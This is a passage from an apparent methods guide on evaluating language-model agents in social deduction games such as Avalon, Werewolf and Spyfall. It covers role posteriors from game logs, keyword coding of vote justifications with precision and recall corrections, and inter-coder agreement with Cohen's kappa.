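The main test used 21 six-player Avalon games played by people. The solver or model was scored on the average probability it gave to each player's true role, including the role of the player whose viewpoint it took. From the viewpoint of a loyal servant, who has no special information, the solver scored 0.60 and random guessing scored 0.33. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.13 on its own and 0.12 when its prompt included the solver's results.

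These scores probably understate what the models could deduce, because the models lost points on facts that needed no deduction. A servant knows its own role, and giving that role a probability of 1 would earn 0.17 even if every other answer earned nothing. In the 44 Mafia games, a mafia player knows everyone's role, yet GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.59 to 0.67 from that viewpoint. Xu, Meng and colleagues attribute this to hallucination and confusion over the dialogue, but the prompts may also have failed to make the private information clear.

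For informed roles, much of the solver's score comes from the information given with the role. Merlin, for example, knows which players are evil. A Merlin who used only that knowledge and guessed the remaining roles in proportion would score 0.61 by the same measure, while the solver scored 0.63 to 0.65. The published table lists 0.40 for random guessing, which makes the solver's advantage look larger.

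A larger set of 12,699 Avalon games contains missions and votes but no chat. In its six-player games, the solver scored 0.42 from a servant's viewpoint and the language model scored 0.29. With the solver's results in its prompt, the model reached 0.39, so it could use those results when it didn't also have to read dialogue.

The probability for each player is a safer basis for judging votes than the solver's single best assignment. In the Mafia games, the hard constraints establish only that the night's victims were innocent, so many assignments tie for first place. A random choice among them would be right for about 70% of players, but the solver's choice was right for 90%. The order in which the program listed the tied assignments probably raised the solver's accuracy.

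Xu, Meng and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. None of these scored above 0.17 as a servant, and the researchers conclude that language models have a conceptual limitation that making them larger will not fix. However, none of the five models they tried was a reasoning model, and the full-size DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did much better in the Avalon games of Rahimirad and colleagues.

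### A factor graph for Avalon

Rahimirad and colleagues built an agent called GRAIL for six-player Avalon with two evil players and no special roles. It represents its beliefs as a factor graph, which links the unknowns, here the players' roles, through rules and probabilities. One rule requires exactly two evil players, and a small neural network uses the teams, votes and mission results so far to estimate how likely each player is to be evil. The neural network learned from more than 100,000 games between people, although 2,500 to 5,000 would have been enough.

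For each player, a language model reads the chat and GRAIL's current belief, then outputs whether the belief should be higher, lower or the same. GRAIL converts this output into a starting probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, and the graph combines it with the record of play. The value of β starts small and grows during the game. GRAIL approves a team only if it rates every member more likely good than evil.

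On the good side, GRAIL with GPT-4.1 won 75% of 80 games, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, and o4-mini won about 40%. GRAIL won only three more games than DeepSeek-R1. Its advantage was that it wrote far less, about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per game compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents. Its votes also distinguished all-good teams from teams with an evil member better than the other agents' votes did, especially late in the game.

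GRAIL still won 75% of its games with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, when the language model had no influence on its beliefs. When its beliefs came only from the language model, its results fell sharply as the model got smaller. The mission and vote record therefore supplied most of the information GRAIL needed against other agents.

GRAIL also played alongside one human against two human opponents. Its side won 10 of 15 games, compared with 4 of 15 for o4-mini's side (p = 0.054). The chat affected GRAIL's beliefs more in these games than in games between agents.

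GRAIL computes its belief about each player by comparing the best assignment in which the player is evil with the best one in which the player is good. It doesn't add up all the assignments of each kind, so its beliefs are not quite the probabilities that an analyst needs. In the five-player example, the four remaining pairs are equally likely, so this method would give everyone 1/2 and hide the difference between A and D. In real games, the neural network's estimates usually break such ties. A loyal player in six-player Avalon has only ten possible evil pairs to consider, so an analyst can add up the probabilities directly.

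### A theorem prover in Undercover

In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied attributional inference, the process of working out the hidden intention behind what someone says or does. They used a version of Undercover with five citizens and one spy, in which nobody may lie about their word.

The simplest of the three agents described its word and voted directly from the conversation. The second inferred which side each player was on, including itself, before describing its word or voting. The third also used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks logical proofs. A language model collected a player's descriptions, added general rules about the world and translated everything into formal logic. The prover then tried to derive the agent's own word from these statements. If the proof failed, the agent had a reason to suspect that the player held the other word.

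As spies, the agents with the prover won 17.1% of their games, those that only inferred sides won 13.8%, and the simplest ones won 9.6%. Each kind played 240 games (30 for each combination of four models and two kinds of opposing team), so these rates correspond to 41, 33 and 23 wins. The gap between the first two rates is about the size of its standard error. The schedule also favored the prover agents. No kind of spy faced citizens of its own kind, so the prover spies met only the two weaker kinds of citizen, while the simplest spies met only the two stronger kinds.

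A spy's win rate mainly reflects how well it blends in. The results for citizens show more directly how well players find the spy. In those results, the groups with the prover voted out slightly fewer innocent players than the groups that only inferred sides. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Mistral-Medium and Mixtral-8x22B, all now old.

Quan and colleagues banned lying because false statements would contradict the facts about a player's true word, and a prover can derive anything from a contradiction. They argue that logic therefore can't reliably deduce the true roles in games such as Werewolf. This is a problem only if the program treats players' statements as true. "Dan is the seer" may be false, but "Dan claimed to be the seer" is a fact about the game. Enumeration can use that fact by estimating how likely a player in each role would be to make the claim.

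### The assumptions about liars

That likelihood is the weakest part of the method. Even the count of pairs in the five-player example assumes that a team with two spies fails as often as a team with one. If two spies on the same team always let the mission succeed to protect each other, both failures must have come from teams with exactly one spy. Only the pairs AD and BC would remain, so each of the four players would have a 1/2 probability of being a spy, and the vote for D would be as good as a vote for any of the other three.

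An analyst can vary the assumption. Let r be the failure rate of a two-spy team divided by that of a one-spy team. After the two failures, A's probability of being a spy is (2r + 1)/(2r + 2) and D's is 1/(2r + 2), while B and C stay at 1/2. If each spy sabotages independently 70% of the time, r is 1.3, which gives A 0.78 and D 0.22. For any r above zero, A is the most likely spy and D the least likely, so the vote for D is poor unless pairs of spies never sabotage. Ada's vote is similarly robust, since Dan remains the best target unless villagers are more than one and a half times as likely as werewolves to tell this lie.

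Another option is to learn the likelihoods from past games, as Rahimirad and colleagues did. But their data came from human players, and language models may lie differently.

When the players are language models, an analyst can sometimes get the probability of a clue from the model that gave it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this for Chameleon in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They gave the speaking model the same history under each possible identity of the chameleon and recorded the probability it assigned to the clue it had given. Suppose three suspects are equally likely to be the chameleon, and the speaker would give a certain clue 2% of the time if it knew the secret word but 0.5% of the time as the chameleon. Hearing that clue lowers the speaker's probability of being the chameleon from 1/3 to 1/9. The method needs access to the model's word probabilities, so it does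 not work for human players or for models whose providers hide them.

Sobotka and colleagues used these likelihoods to check whether models revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, reading beliefs from the models' internal activity as well as from their answers. The correlation between the models' revisions and the correct ones weakened as games went on. In Chameleon, the correlation for internal beliefs had fallen below half its initial value by the third turn.

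An analyst can also give less weight to speakers who have lost credibility, which the formula in CSP4SDG does not do. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, each event changes the log odds of a role by the product of the event's weight, its direction and the speaker's credibility. The researchers set these factors by hand and do not present the result as an exact posterior. In 150 games with deepseek-chat agents, where only the village side received the estimates, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 38% by chance. On average, werewolves received a probability only four percentage points higher than innocent players did. When the estimates differ this little between players, an agent that votes for its second or third suspect has not clearly made a mistake.

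### Errors in reading the transcript

Any mistake the language model makes in extracting claims becomes part of the standard used to judge the agents. If B says "I doubt that D is a spy" and the extractor records "D is a spy", D comes out as almost certainly a spy under the assertion weight in CSP4SDG. An agent that understood B correctly would then appear to have voted badly.

A formal proof does not prevent such mistakes. Quan and colleagues give an example of a good translation in which the original sentence says that a wolf is an animal that does not live in trees. But they write the formula backwards, so that any animal that does not live in trees is a wolf. A prover could correctly derive from this formula that a cow is a wolf. Their system repairs faulty syntax and repeats proof attempts until two agree, but neither step would catch a false rule.

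Xu, Meng and colleagues report that two authors compared the extracted constraints with the original text of the dialogue games and found no errors. This is strong evidence that the extracted constraints are correct. But the check for missing items covered only hard events, such as deaths and mission results, so the extractor could still have missed claims made in conversation.

Rahimirad and colleagues limit the damage from a weaker language model by giving it less influence. When they scored the models' "higher" answers as accusations of evil players, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 for the 405B version. As β rose from 0.05 to 0.25, the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs fell from 0.89 to 0.76 with the 8B model but stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 with the 405B model.

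In The Resistance and Avalon, an analyst can avoid the problem by first computing the posterior from missions and votes alone, since the game program records those without error. The first day of Werewolf provides almost no such records, so the analyst can instead remove the extracted claims one at a time, see which removals change the verdict on a vote, and check those claims by hand. For Ada's vote, the analyst would read the two sentences in which Dan reported the night's check.

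## Counting keywords and patterns in justifications

A posterior shows which votes the evidence supported, but an agent can choose the best target for a poor reason. Many logs also contain agents' written justifications for their votes, often thousands of them. A keyword coder is a program that assigns each justification to a category using a fixed list of words or text patterns. It can process a whole log in seconds and always gives the same text the same label.

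### Building the coder

The analyst starts by choosing categories. One justification can belong to several of them.

| Category | Words and phrases to look for | A false hit |
|---|---|---|
| Cited vote or contradiction | contradict, inconsistent, changed their story, voted against | "Nothing Dan said was inconsistent" |
| Role claim | claimed to be, claimed to have checked | "Nobody has claimed to be the seer" |
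| Tone | certain, confident, nervous, aggressive | "I am certain it's Dan" |
| Silence | quiet, silent, hardly said, hasn't spoken | "It was a quiet night and nobody died" |
| Defensiveness | defensive, deflecting, overexplaining | "Eva had no reason to be defensive" |
| Following others | agree with, voting with, as Dan said | "I don't agree with Dan" |

The word lists then become regular expressions, a notation for text patterns that can include alternatives, word endings and gaps. The expression `\bquiet(er|ly)?\b` matches "quiet", "quieter" and "quietly", but not "disquiet", because `\b` marks the edge of a word.

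Without these marks, a program finds its keywords inside other words. The code in *Team 28 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, a hackathon entry, raises a player's suspicion score for each listed word that occurs anywhere in a message. The list includes "lying", "liar" and "kill", so the sentence "I'm relying on a familiar skill" would add three points. The same code detects votes by reading the word after "vote" or "vote for". It would record "I won't vote for Ada" as a vote for Ada. This agent used its counts to play the game, but an analyst's patterns can fail in the same ways.

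Next, the coder has to work out which player each phrase describes, because a remark about Finn's silence is not a reason to vote against Eva. "Dan", "player 4" and "the first speaker" may all be the same person. *CSP4SDG* uses a language model to extract the claims, then a program to convert such variants to a standard name. A keyword coder can use a lookup table, but a table can't resolve "they" or "the other seer".

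A common rule for negation discards a keyword match if "not", "no", "never" or "nothing" appears in the few words before it. This correctly excludes "Nothing Dan said was inconsistent" but wrongly excludes "Dan's story is not only inconsistent but impossible". Reported opinions can also be miscounted. In "Dan says Eva is defensive", the opinion is Dan's, and the voter may be repeating it or about to reject it. The coder can attribute words that follow "says" or "thinks" to the player named before the verb and store them separately.

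The simplest method is to count each category at most once per justification. Ben's justification in the invented game contains both "hardly said" and "quiet", but gives only one reason. Counting every keyword match would make an agent that repeats itself look as if it relied more on silence as a reason. Longer justifications can also contain more keywords, so comparisons between models should account for length.

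Finally, the analyst compares the shares by role, model and vote accuracy. The analyst should count the werewolves' justifications separately, as with votes, and also the seer's, since only the seer can cite its own night check. First-day votes should be compared with other first-day votes, because nobody can yet cite an earlier vote. To check accuracy, the analyst takes the votes whose justifications mention silence, for example, and compares their hit rate with the chance baseline for those votes.

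The rest of the log helps to interpret the counts. In early tests described in *carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals*, models tended to suspect whichever player was due to speak last in the first round, saying that the player "hasn't said anything yet". A keyword coder would correctly label this reason as silence, but only the speaking order shows that the player had not yet had a turn.

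### The coder on three votes

The patterns in the table give the following labels for the invented game.

| Voter | Phrases found | Labels | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | "claimed to have checked" | Role claim | Incomplete: misses the contradiction |
| Ben | "hardly said", "Quiet" | Silence | Yes |
| Cleo | "certain", "voting with" | Tone, following others | Yes |

Ben's label is correct because the justification rests entirely on Finn's silence. Cleo's labels are also correct. Ada gave the best argument of the three, but the coder finds no cited vote or contradiction in it. It misses the contradiction because Ada described Dan's two incompatible reports without using a word such as "contradict" or "inconsistent". A summary of this log would therefore count none of the three agents as citing a contradiction.

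The analyst could add a pattern for "claimed" followed by "then claimed". It would match Ada's justification, but also "Dan claimed to be the seer, then claimed that Eva was a werewolf", which describes no contradiction. Patterns written to fit particular sentences often work poorly on new ones, so the analyst should develop the list on one set of games and test it on another.

### Checking the labels by hand

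A person tests the coding program by reading a random sample of justifications without seeing the program's labels. For example, the sample might have 200 justifications and the category might be citing evidence, where evidence means a vote, a contradiction or another fact of the game.

| | Cites evidence | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the coder | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 105 | 140 |
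| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, here 45/60, or 0.75. Recall is the share of all correct items that the coder flags, here 45/80, or 0.56. To measure recall, someone has to read the unflagged justifications too, because they include the 35 correct items the coder missed.

The naive share of justifications that cite evidence is 60/200, or 30%. The corrected share is

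flagged share × precision / recall = 0.30 × 0.75 / 0.5625 = 0.40

A plausible total doesn't prove that the coder works, because false flags can offset misses. Here, 15 false flags offset some of the 35 misses, so the naive share is only ten percentage points too low. With 35 false flags, the share would have been exactly right, even though nearly half of the flags would have been wrong.

Within the sample, the correction only reproduces the reader's count of 80, but it is useful for the justifications that nobody has read. If the sample came from a log of 5,000 justifications and the coder flags 1,500 of them, about 2,000 probably cite evidence. The margin of error is about plus or minus 300 if the justifications are independent, and wider if those from the same game resemble each other.

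The correction can fail on a different set of justifications, because precision depends on how common the category is. Suppose the coder flags 19% of a batch of first-day votes, when there is less evidence to cite. Using the old precision would give a corrected share of 25%. It is usually safer to assume that the coder makes the same errors on the same kinds of text. It flagged 56% of the justifications that cited evidence and 12.5% (15/120) of those that did not. If p is the true share, then

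flagged share = 0.5625p + 0.125(1 − p)

When the flagged share is 19%, p is 15%. Precision would then have fallen from 0.75 to 0.44, so most of the flags in this batch would be false.

### When error rates differ between models

Suppose two models each write 200 justifications and cite evidence in 80 of them. The first often uses the words "contradiction" and "inconsistent", so the coder finds 64 of its 80, a recall of 0.8. The second describes the facts as Ada did, so the coder finds only 32, a recall of 0.4. The coder also wrongly flags 15 justifications from each model, so it counts 79 (39.5%) for the first and 47 (23.5%) for the second.

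The two models cite evidence equally often, but the coder shows a gap of 16 percentage points. That gap would pass an ordinary significance test, since random variation would rarely produce one so large. Collecting more games would only shrink the margin of error around the wrong estimate.

The remedy is to measure precision and recall for each model separately. Estimating recall to within ten percentage points requires nearly 100 justifications that truly belong to the category. If 40% of a model's justifications belong, a person has to read about 240 per model, or 2,400 for ten models. The same problem affects comparisons by role and by vote accuracy, since villagers who vote correctly may phrase their reasons differently from those who don't.

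### Word counts and lying

Researchers used word counts to look for liars long before language models played these games. *Putting the Con in Context* (2022) traces this work on Mafia back to Zhou and Sung's 2008 study of an online Chinese game. Deceivers in that study wrote less than the other players, although deceivers in an earlier email experiment had written more.

De Ruiter and Kachergis (2018), in *The Mafiascum Dataset*, tested such cues on 685 forum games played by people. They combined everything a player wrote in a game into one document, giving 9,676 documents averaging 3,940 words. They took 18 cues from a review of 44 earlier studies, including pronouns, negative emotion words and sentence length. Six cues differed reliably between mafia and town players, but only two of them in the direction expected from the review. A classifier using the hand-picked features reached an AUROC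 of 0.566. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen mafia document as more suspicious than a randomly chosen town document, so guessing would score 0.5.

These results are evidence against using general word lists to detect lies. Labeling justifications is easier, because the coder only has to identify the stated reason, but the reversed cues suggest that a list borrowed from another setting may mislead. Word counts may also miss some deception, because an evasive answer need not contain any particular word. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that deceptive speech in 1,100 Among Us games between language-model agents was mostly equivocation, not outright falsehood.

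### One word in Chinese Werewolf

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much can depend on a single entry in a word list. Cui, Yang and colleagues analyzed 5,404 public statements by 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. They counted words in 12 categories, such as certainty, aggression and emotional intensification, using a list they had fixed before analyzing these games. The texts were speeches, not justifications for votes, but the method is the same.

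The score for a category is

S = 100 × (T + P) / n

where n is the number of words in the statement, T is the number of words that contain a keyword, and P is the number of times that keywords of three or more characters occur in the raw text. A long keyword can therefore count twice. In a statement of 50 words, one two-character keyword gives a score of 2, while one three-character keyword can give 4.

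Cui and colleagues compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers and left out special roles such as the seer, because those roles give players different things to talk about. A classifier trained on the wording of statements could tell the village's special roles from its ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, and werewolves from villagers with 88.1% accuracy. The words that separate two groups may therefore reflect their roles in the game rather than deception.

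The comparison also adjusted for each model's usual style and for statement length. The length adjustment was imperfect because the platform cut statements off at 240 characters, and 22% were at or near that limit. After these adjustments, werewolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than villagers did, and fewer aggressive words.

Werewolves also scored higher on emotional intensification, but almost all of the difference came from one keyword, *tai* ("too"). The difference was 0.139, or about one extra hit in every 700 words. Cui and colleagues removed the category's 13 keywords one at a time. Without *tai*, the difference fell to 0.002. Removing any other keyword left it between 0.134 and 0.146.

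The Chinese word *tai* ("too") is a poor sign of emotion. One werewolf used it to call two matching inspection reports too much of a coincidence, which is an argument about evidence. Another wrote that something did "not really" support a theory, using a Chinese phrase that contains *tai*. Both uses matched the keyword list for emotional intensification.

Three people also rated 392 of the statements for emotional emphasis. They rated werewolves higher on average, which matched the word counts, but the ratings and word counts correlated only weakly across individual statements (0.157). Werewolves also used more words expressing certainty, but the raters saw no clear difference in how often the two roles made confident claims with little basis.

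Repeating the measurement on new text with the same list does not expose a fault like this. Cui and colleagues had six models write speeches for the same game situations, once as a villager and once as a werewolf told to speak like a villager. The emotion score was again higher for the werewolf, by 0.095, and the difference again disappeared when *tai* was excluded. The second result therefore did not provide independent support for an emotional difference.

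In another of the study's comparisons, a model's style could be mistaken for an effect of its role. For each model, Cui and colleagues subtracted the average emotion score of all villagers from the score of that model's werewolves. In the first round, Gemini 3 Flash's werewolves scored 0.245 above the villagers and DeepSeek V3.2's scored 0.181 below. The villagers came from all 12 models, so a model that says "too" often in every role would look like an emotional werewolf. A fairer comparison would be between each model's werewolves and its own villagers. The researchers present these figures as descriptive, and their main analysis adjusts for the model.

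### Memories and reputations in Avalon

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, used short lists to study what agents remember from one game to the next. Five GPT-5.1 agents, set to low reasoning effort, played 50 games of Avalon in a row. After each game, the program revealed all the roles, and every agent wrote observations about the others, which the agents received in later games.

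Ellawela found 105 references to earlier games by searching the discussions for "past games", "last game", "usually", "tends to", "historically", "track record" and "previous". Each game has at least three missions, with at least five messages of discussion per mission, so 50 games contain at least 750 messages. If all 105 references come from this 50-game series, they appear in at most 14% of messages.

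Some of the patterns are too broad. "Previous" also matches "the previous mission", which belongs to the current game, and "usually" matches general advice such as "evil players usually avoid an early failure". Other patterns are too narrow. One of Ellawela's examples, in which Bob says that two players "both tend to play pretty straightforwardly early", does not match "tends to" or any other phrase on the list. Ellawela does not report precision or recall for the search, so the true number could be higher or lower than 105.

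A second list had 15 descriptive words, which Ellawela counted in the observations written after each game. The table shows how often two of these words described three of the players, grouped by the role the player had just played.

| Player | "Straightforward", when good | "Straightforward", when evil | "Subtle", when good | "Subtle", when evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 28 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
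| Bob | 27 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Eve | 16 | 1 | 9 | 16 |

The difference for "straightforward" is far too large to be due to chance. The counts for "subtle" are harder to compare, because three of the five players are good in each game. Over 50 games, a player would be good about 30 times and evil about 20 times. Four others write about the player each time, so there are about 120 observations of good play and 80 of evil play. Bob's counts of 16 after evil games and 12 after good games are therefore about 20% and 10% of the observations, a wider gap than in the raw counts. Alice's 3 and 6 become 4% and 5%, which are nearly the same.

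The agents already knew the true roles when they wrote these words. An agent that has just learned that Bob was evil may call his behavior "subtle" when it would otherwise have called the same behavior "straightforward". The counts show that descriptions depend on the role, as Ellawela says, but they are not evidence that the agents could tell the roles apart during play. To test that, an analyst would have to count words written before the roles were revealed.

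Ellawela also used word counts to measure reputation. By game 20, Alice and Diana had received the most positive descriptions and Bob and Eve the fewest. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana went on 46% more approved missions than Bob and Eve. This fits the idea that players with good reputations are invited more often, but the comparison covers only four players. Positive words such as "straightforward" also went mostly to players who had held good roles, so the counts partly reflect who was dealt those roles in the first 20 games.

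### Naming other agents in vote justifications

Counting names is simpler than counting descriptions because the list of names is short and complete. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) counted names in a law-making game with no hidden roles. In each round, every agent proposes a rule for a legal dilemma, votes for one proposal and briefly explains the vote. The ten models were all open, and some were already old, such as Llama 2 from 2023.

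The peer-mention rate is the share of votes whose justification names the agent voted for. In groups with one agent of each model, it was 54.2% for Phi4-Reasoning and 52.5% for Llama3, but 10.8% for both Gemma3 and Qwen3. Each model cast 120 votes in these groups. When every agent in a group was the same model, Llama3's rate rose to 76%, while Phi4-Mini-Reasoning's fell from 27.5% to 1%.

The rate of these mentions is a good measure of how often a model names its choice, but a weak measure of how much it defers to others. Hota and Jokinen treat the mentions as signs of endorsement and deference, but an agent that writes "this rule protects users best" endorses a proposal just as much as one that also names the proposal's author. Some of the names Llama3 mentions may also be its own, since it voted for itself in 44% of rounds in the mixed groups.

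In Werewolf, counting mentions of the target would be even less informative, because an accusation nearly always names the accused. It is useful to count mentions of third players instead, such as Dan in Cleo's "I'm voting with Dan". The coder still has to check the words around the name, because Ada also mentions a third player, Ben, but only as someone Dan claimed to have checked.

### Fixed patterns compared with language models

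Labels can come from a language model instead of a word list. In the SocialGym project, He and colleagues tried both methods on 4,769 speeches from Survivor and Dead Last, two elimination games without secret teams. The labels marked where a speaker declared an alliance with a named player or called for a joint vote against a named player. The researchers then checked whether the speaker's next vote was consistent with the declaration or call.

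The study used three labelers: a set of fixed sentence patterns, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5. The share of declarations and calls for a joint vote that speakers kept differed by no more than two percentage points between labelers. The order of the ten playing models was also nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.88. By Qwen's labels, speakers followed their own calls 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

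Qwen also found declarations and calls that the fixed patterns had missed. He et al. checked 40 of these extra labels by hand and confirmed 34, or 85%. The patterns therefore had a recall problem, but the kept rates hardly changed. Such a rate is reliable as long as speakers keep the promises the patterns miss about as often as those the patterns find.

Missed promises can still distort a count of how often models make them. Qwen found a declaration or call in 70% of GPT-5-mini's speeches and 23% of GPT-4o's. If a set of patterns caught all of GPT-4o's but only half of GPT-5-mini's, the measured gap would shrink from 47 percentage points to 12, and the agreement on kept rates would not reveal the error.

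Pattern matching works best when the analyst knows the exact words to look for. He et al. searched Chameleon discussions for the secret word and Spyfall discussions for the secret location. In Chameleon, 36 of 40 matches checked by hand stated or confirmed the secret word, and the other four only mentioned it as one possibility. In Spyfall, 30 of 32 were correct. These checks measure only precision, so they don't count the times an agent gave the secret away by describing it without naming it.

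Interpreting even a correct match may require checking what was said earlier in the conversation. In 15 of the 91 Spyfall games in which a non-spy named the location, the spy had named it first, so the non-spy's matching words did not reveal it.

### A real contradiction or a stock phrase

If its error rates are known, a keyword coder can show what agents say and how often. It is particularly good at detecting change, such as when an analyst alters one instruction in the prompt and reruns the same model, because the same keyword list applies to both sets of games. However, the new prompt may also change the model's vocabulary, which would change the coder's recall.

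The coder cannot check whether a reason is true. Suppose Cleo had written "Eva's story is inconsistent, so I'm voting with Dan." The coder would label this as citing a contradiction, and a human who read only the justification might agree. But in the log, Eva had only called Dan's claim a lie, so she had given no story that could be inconsistent. Ada had found a real contradiction, but the coder would not give her justification this label.

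An analyst can test whether a model uses "inconsistent" as a stock phrase by checking its use against the game log. A program can pick out players who have demonstrably contradicted themselves, such as a supposed seer who reports two different checks for the same night. The analyst then compares how often the word appears in justifications for votes against those players and for votes against everyone else. If the rates are 30% and 3%, the word usually refers to a real contradiction. If they are 30% and 27%, the model uses the word almost regardless of whether the player has contradicted themselves.

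The first result would still leave faithfulness open, since an agent can mention a real contradiction after choosing its target for another reason.

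## Coding justifications by people and by language models

A person can compare a justification with the game log to check whether the contradiction it cites is real, which a keyword coder cannot do. Thematic coding turns such readings into data by having several people assign each passage to a category under written rules. The analyst then measures how often they agree. Because this is slow, many recent studies have a language model do most of the coding and people check a sample.

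### Writing the codebook

A codebook is a list of categories, or codes, with rules for applying them. To write one, the analyst samples logs that cover every model and both early and late votes. The analyst then reads the sample without fixed categories and notes what each justification relies on. Notes that recur become codes. Each code needs a definition, an example and a rule for borderline cases.

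For the invented game, one code could be "real contradiction". It applies when a justification relies on two conflicting things that a player said or did, and the coder can find both in the log. Ada's justification qualifies, but "Eva's story is inconsistent, so I'm voting with Dan" does not, because Eva had told no story. The coders would also need a rule for players who change their suspicions after new evidence, since such a change can look like a contradiction but isn't one.

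Several coders then label the same justifications independently. They discuss their disagreements, rewrite the unclear rules and label a new batch. The final agreement figure should come from a batch they labeled after the last rule change, since discussing an item makes coders agree on it.

The coders should read the log only up to the vote, without the model's name, the true roles or the outcome. Someone who knows that Dan is a werewolf may find Ada's argument more convincing than it was at the time.

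### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two coders read the same 100 justifications and decide whether each one relies on evidence.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But if each coder had said yes to a random 40%, both would have said yes to 16% and no to 36%, so they would have agreed on 52% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

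κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more coders.

Kappa becomes misleading when nearly every item gets the same label. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people and a language model check 200 analyses of Avalon games against several criteria. On one criterion, each person passed all 200 analyses and the model passed 199. Each person therefore agreed with the model on 99.5% of the analyses, but this was also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa was zero. Analysts should therefore publish the raw counts alongside kappa.

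A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right. Two coders who both believe every claim of inconsistency would agree perfectly and be wrong about Eva.

### Reasoning failures in SpyGame

*Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game* (Kim, Seo and Kim, 2024) applies thematic coding to SpyGame, a version of Spyfall with six citizens and one spy. The spy wins if it guesses the secret location or if the others vote out a citizen. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B, all now long out of date, played the spy in 168 games against citizens run by GPT-4 or the weaker Llama 2.

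Three annotators drafted labels for abnormal reasoning from 15 randomly chosen logs, with the model names hidden. They repeated the process five times between December 2023 and June 2024, then labeled 506 reasoning steps, each consisting of the text a model writes when deciding on an action.

| Category | What happens | Frequency | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissociation | The spy treats its own words as another player's clue | 59 of 506 steps | 0.65 |
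| Memory distortion | The spy relies on something that did not happen | 32 of 506 steps | 0.49 |
| Character ambiguity | The spy reasons as if it were a citizen | 21 of 506 steps | 0.56 |
| Exposure | A citizen states the secret location outright | 125 of 729 citizen utterances | 0.79 |

Dissociation and memory distortion are hard to detect without the log because the reasoning seems to rely on evidence. Llama 2, playing as Player4, used Player4's description of a well-lit, well-ventilated place to infer that the location was an office. GPT-3.5 cited a conversation between two players who had not spoken to each other.

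Kim and colleagues compared the errors with scores based on game events, such as how often the spy worked out the location. They conclude that dissociation and memory distortion may hinder inference. GPT-4 fits this pattern. Against GPT-4 citizens, it had the lowest rates of both errors, and it worked out the location in 62% of its games. Kim and colleagues also describe GPT-3.5 as having the most errors and the weakest inference, but this conflicts with their figures. GPT-3.5 worked out the location in 29% of its games and Llama 2 in only 10%, and the two models had almost identical rates of memory distortion. GPT-3.5 came last only in the success rate of its announced guesses, and Llama 2 announced none.

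The study also links character ambiguity to getting caught. GPT-3.5 never confused its role in the games against GPT-4 citizens, who caught it in only one of its 14 defeats. But the other 13 defeats came from wrong guesses, which end the game, so the citizens had little chance to catch it. Four models are too few to establish either link. A better test would compare the same model's games with and without the error.

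### Giving the codebook to a language model

To automate the coding, the analyst gives a language model the codebook, the log up to the vote and one justification, and asks for a code and the log lines that support it. A model that reports a real contradiction in Eva's story would have to quote two conflicting statements by Eva, and a person can quickly check whether they are in the log.

The prompt should leave out the true roles and the names of the playing models. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that labels stating where a text came from could alone shift judges' verdicts, and that texts labeled as human did best. Swapping the date labels "2025" and "1950" between two texts shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points on one dataset.

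Comparing a language model's labels with human ratings of a sample shows how far to trust the labels. In the study by Cui and colleagues, the three raters scored speeches from 0 to 3 for emotional emphasis and other behavior, without knowing the speakers' roles or models. Werewolves scored 0.42 points higher than villagers for disproportionate defensive explanation, although the study's word list had shown no difference in defensiveness. A language model's ratings of the same speeches correlated with the human averages at 0.67 to 0.92, depending on the scale. Language models had helped select most of these scales, partly based on how consistently the models could rate speeches on them, so agreement might be lower on other scales.

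The wording of the instructions also affects the model's ratings. In an earlier check by Cui and colleagues, an alternative wording changed between 8 and 53 of 200 model ratings on each scale.

Agreement between language models and human coders varies by task. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), people and Qwen3.6-27B coded the behavior of deceptive agents in 48 logs. Kappa was 0.79 between the people and 0.71 between people and the model. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts relabeled transcripts of cooperating agents without seeing the automated judge's labels. Kappa between the judge and the experts' majority ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across four categories. Yang and colleagues had two team members relabel 150 Werewolf messages that Claude Opus 4.6 had annotated. Agreement was 96%, but that figure is hard to interpret without the frequency of each label.

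A second model, preferably from another developer, can label the whole log, and a person can review the disagreements. There may be many. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) reports kappas of only 0.47 and 0.58 on two tasks among several model judges of murder-mystery games. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can make the same mistake.

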